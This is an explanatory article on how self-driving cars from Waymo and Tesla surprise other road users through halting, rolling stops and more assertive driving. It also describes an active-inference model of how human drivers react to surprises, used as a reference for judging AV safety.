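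Slowing down and stopping near people are careful, and each of the car's movements would have been reasonable at another moment. But the adults had already declined the car's offer to let them cross, and by waiting 11 seconds it in effect repeated the offer, then withdrew it when they accepted. A policy that doesn't receive gestures as an input can't distinguish a family that is waving the car on from one that is about to step out.

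Brown describes another encounter in The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*. At a four-way stop, another driver is slow to enter the junction, and the self-driving car halts, where a human might have waved, sounded the horn or looked at the other driver. Brown's team identifies five ways a car can communicate through movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Other people therefore read meaning into a stop, whether or not the developers intended any. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown, who now leads a project on AVs in Stockholm, says that people show their intentions by driving slowly at some times and quickly at others.

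The videos are good evidence that these misunderstandings happen and of how they unfold, but not of how often they happen. If enthusiasts filmed 1,000 hours and uploaded the 18 most interesting, a mistake that appears once an hour in the uploads might happen only once in 55 hours of driving. The uploads could also make mistakes look rarer than they are, since fans of a car may prefer to share drives that went well. Brown writes that halting was the cars' most common behaviour in unusual situations, but this describes only the situations in the videos.

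News reports have the same limitation. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), a San Francisco resident describes six Cruise robotaxis standing at a junction for 20 minutes. To calculate how often this happens, the city would need to know how many junctions the cars had crossed without trouble.

### Tesla's rolling stops

An AV can also annoy people by obeying the law. Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, especially when nobody else is there. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), used to do this too. Jalopnik's *Why A Tesla Using FSD Running A Stop Sign Isn't Necessarily Terrible* describes a video of a Tesla rolling past a stop sign at night at about 4 miles per hour, and notes that most drivers have done the same on empty streets.

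The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, did not accept this as a defence. Tesla recalled the software in early 2022. According to Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops*, an article on a vendor's blog, an over-the-air update removed the capability entirely, and no car had to visit a workshop.

Tesla's rolling stop was probably a feature programmed by engineers, not a habit a network learned from recorded drivers. Tesla could remove it separately with one update, and owners describe it as a function the regulator "disabled". The update alone doesn't prove this, because a new rule could also override a learned habit.

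A policy trained by behaviour cloning could easily learn to roll through stop signs, since many of the drivers it copies do. If developers removed those examples from the training data, the policy might stop lawfully but be slow to set off again. Suppose the recordings contain 600 approaches to an empty junction, 100 of them with full stops, and 400 approaches with another car present, 360 of them with full stops. Keeping only the full stops would leave 460 examples, of which just 100 show how to leave an empty junction.

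Several Tesla owners complained of this kind of slowness in interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023). One said that rolling stops are normal in some places and that the car now felt less natural. Another blamed the full stops for delays and had started to use the system less. A third often took over at busy junctions because the car hesitated too long. As people inside the car, these owners may care more about delay than a pedestrian would.

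Basenor adds that owners have noticed a "double stop", in which the car halts at the line, creeps forward to see better and halts again. This is lawful and reasonable, but another driver could think the car is going when it creeps. The always-yield car in Yang and colleagues' junction experiment caused similar confusion by creeping.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that a Waymo car may give way even when it has the right of way, to lower the risk of a collision with a careless driver. In San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis became known for this politeness. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it would wait.

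By late 2025 this had changed, as Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. One driver followed two Waymos through a tunnel and watched them change lanes at the same time, which she had never seen anyone do there. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. A Waymo also startled a man on a pedestrian crossing when it began to accelerate just after he had cleared its front.

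Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said passive cars disrupt traffic and Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. One regular passenger said the cars had become more useful. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown, and had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture.

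Ludwick also argued that traffic rules can conflict. A driver must not cross a double yellow line, but must not obstruct traffic either, so someone stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry has to break one rule or the other. People usually go around, and Waymo's cars now do too. This is a reasonable defence of that manoeuvre, but it doesn't cover an illegal U-turn described in Bindley's article, which no other rule required. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were discussing how human the cars' driving had become when a Waymo made the turn in front of them, beside a sign forbidding it.

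The officers pulled the car over and spoke through its loudspeaker to a Waymo employee, who was very apologetic and promised to look into it. They couldn't issue a ticket because California law, which was about to change, didn't let police cite a car without a driver. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop, but the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

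Neither Bindley's examples nor the YouTube videos show how common this driving is. Waymo also didn't say whether it had changed the training data, the rewards or a set of written rules. But the company evidently chose how assertive its cars should be, so how they drive isn't determined only by the human driving they learned from.

The change also leaves people with outdated expectations for a while. Someone who has learned over several years that a Waymo will wait may keep going first after an update makes the car wait less often. The man on the crossing might have been less surprised if a taxi driver had done the same thing. Waymo could test this by recording how often other drivers brake or hesitate near its cars in the weeks before and after an update. If hesitation rose after the update and then fell without further software changes, people were probably adjusting to the new style.

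### Few crashes and many surprises

By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reported 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than among human drivers. A more assertive driving style had evidently not eliminated this large safety benefit. Crash rates are a poor measure of whether other drivers expect what the cars do, because a crash usually requires both a surprise and a failure to recover from it.

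Suppose that an AV surprises another driver once every 100 miles, and that one surprise in 100,000 ends in a crash. The AV would then crash once in 10 million miles, a tenth as often as the average American driver in Yan and colleagues' figures. If it covered 200 miles a day, it would still surprise two drivers daily, and its crash rate would be low partly because those drivers braked in time. An AV can also avoid many crashes without behaving in familiar ways, because it never drives drunk or looks at a phone.

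### A model of a surprised driver

Researchers can now calculate how much time a driver loses to surprise in certain emergencies. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Delft University of Technology and Waymo, simulates a driver who has to avoid a car that suddenly does something wrong. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means making progress in their own lane without hitting anything.

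The simulated driver repeats these steps:

1. **See.** The driver judges the other car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow, which researchers call *looming*. Growth below a certain rate goes unnoticed.
2. **Predict.** The driver imagines many possible paths for the other car. Paths that obey traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way, count as more likely until the other car starts to break those norms.
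3. **Accumulate surprise.** The driver checks how badly the current plan would turn out on those paths and adds the result to a running total.
4. **Replan.** Once the total reaches a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Until then, the driver just extends the old plan.
5. **Act.** Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

The best plan is the one with the lowest *expected free energy*:

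$$
\text{expected free energy} = -(\text{pragmatic value} + \text{epistemic value})
$$

A plan has high pragmatic value if it is expected to keep the car moving at the desired speed, in its lane and clear of other road users, without harsh braking or steering. It has high epistemic value if it is expected to yield useful information, such as what is behind a parked lorry.

Looming helps explain why people react late to distant cars. For a car of width *W* at distance *d*, closing at speed Δ*v*, the apparent size grows at a rate of about *W*Δ*v*/*d*². A car 1.8 metres wide, 20 metres ahead and closing at 1 metre per second grows by 1.8/400, or 0.0045 radians per second. At 40 metres the rate is a quarter of that. The running total of surprise adds a further delay, which is shorter in more urgent situations. If the threshold is 1 and the driver updates the total every 0.2 seconds, surprise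 of 0.05 per update takes 4 seconds to trigger a new plan, and surprise of 0.35 takes 0.6 seconds.

In one simulation, a driver is following another car at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car ahead brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to change pedals, so the driver's car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds. Over many such simulations, response times increased with the initial gap much as they do in published experiments.

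Schumann and colleagues also compared the model with people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where an oncoming car swerved into the participant's lane at one of three angles. Most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane when the angle was steep and towards the roadside when it was shallow. At the middle angle, neither direction was clearly safe and most people crashed. The model showed the same pattern, with a collision rate of 82 per cent at that angle. The rate fell to 52 per cent when the model compared ten times as many plans, which suggests that limited time to think accounts for some of the crashes.

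The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match these two situations, so a third is a stronger test. In a Canadian simulator study, participants had a green light when a car from the right turned into their lane without giving way. If that car started from a standstill, most people avoided it, but if it came round the corner without stopping, they often crashed. The model reproduced this difference without further adjustment, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. However, the study has only 26 human responses for each version. The model's response times also vary less than people's, and about a tenth of the participants facing the moving car crashed without reacting, perhaps because they were distracted.

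Removing parts of the model showed which ones made it react like a human. Without the running total, it reacted much faster and avoided every crash with the car that turned without stopping. Without the assumption that others obey norms, it avoided nearly all of those crashes. In ordinary traffic, though, a driver without that assumption would be far too cautious, because any car in the next lane might swerve. Trusting one another therefore lets people drive smoothly, but it slows their reactions when someone breaks the norm. An AV that behaves unexpectedly leaves the people around it less time to react.

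The researchers also tested ADAPT, a forecaster trained on recorded driving, on the oncoming car. It matched people's behaviour poorly, which they attribute to its simple training objective and the scarcity of emergencies in its data. This supports combining recorded driving with theories of perception and decision-making for situations that are rare in the recordings.

A model of human collision avoidance can serve as a *reference driver*, a standard for judging an AV. Developers simulate a conflict twice, once with the AV and once with the modelled human in its place. If the modelled human avoids the crash and the AV doesn't, the AV needs improvement. Waymo's earlier reference model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. It estimates how long such a driver would take to respond after the situation becomes surprising. The new model also predicts whether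 the driver will brake or swerve, and allows for the driver changing their mind.

This use of a reference driver tests how well an AV reacts to other people's mistakes. Developers could also test whether the AV's own driving is familiar by putting the simulated driver in the other car and measuring how much surprise builds up as the AV approaches. Schumann and colleagues did not try this, and their model isn't ready for it because the simulated driver assumes that the other car won't react. That assumption is a problem at a four-way stop, where whether a car is expected to go or wait depends on what the other driver has just done.
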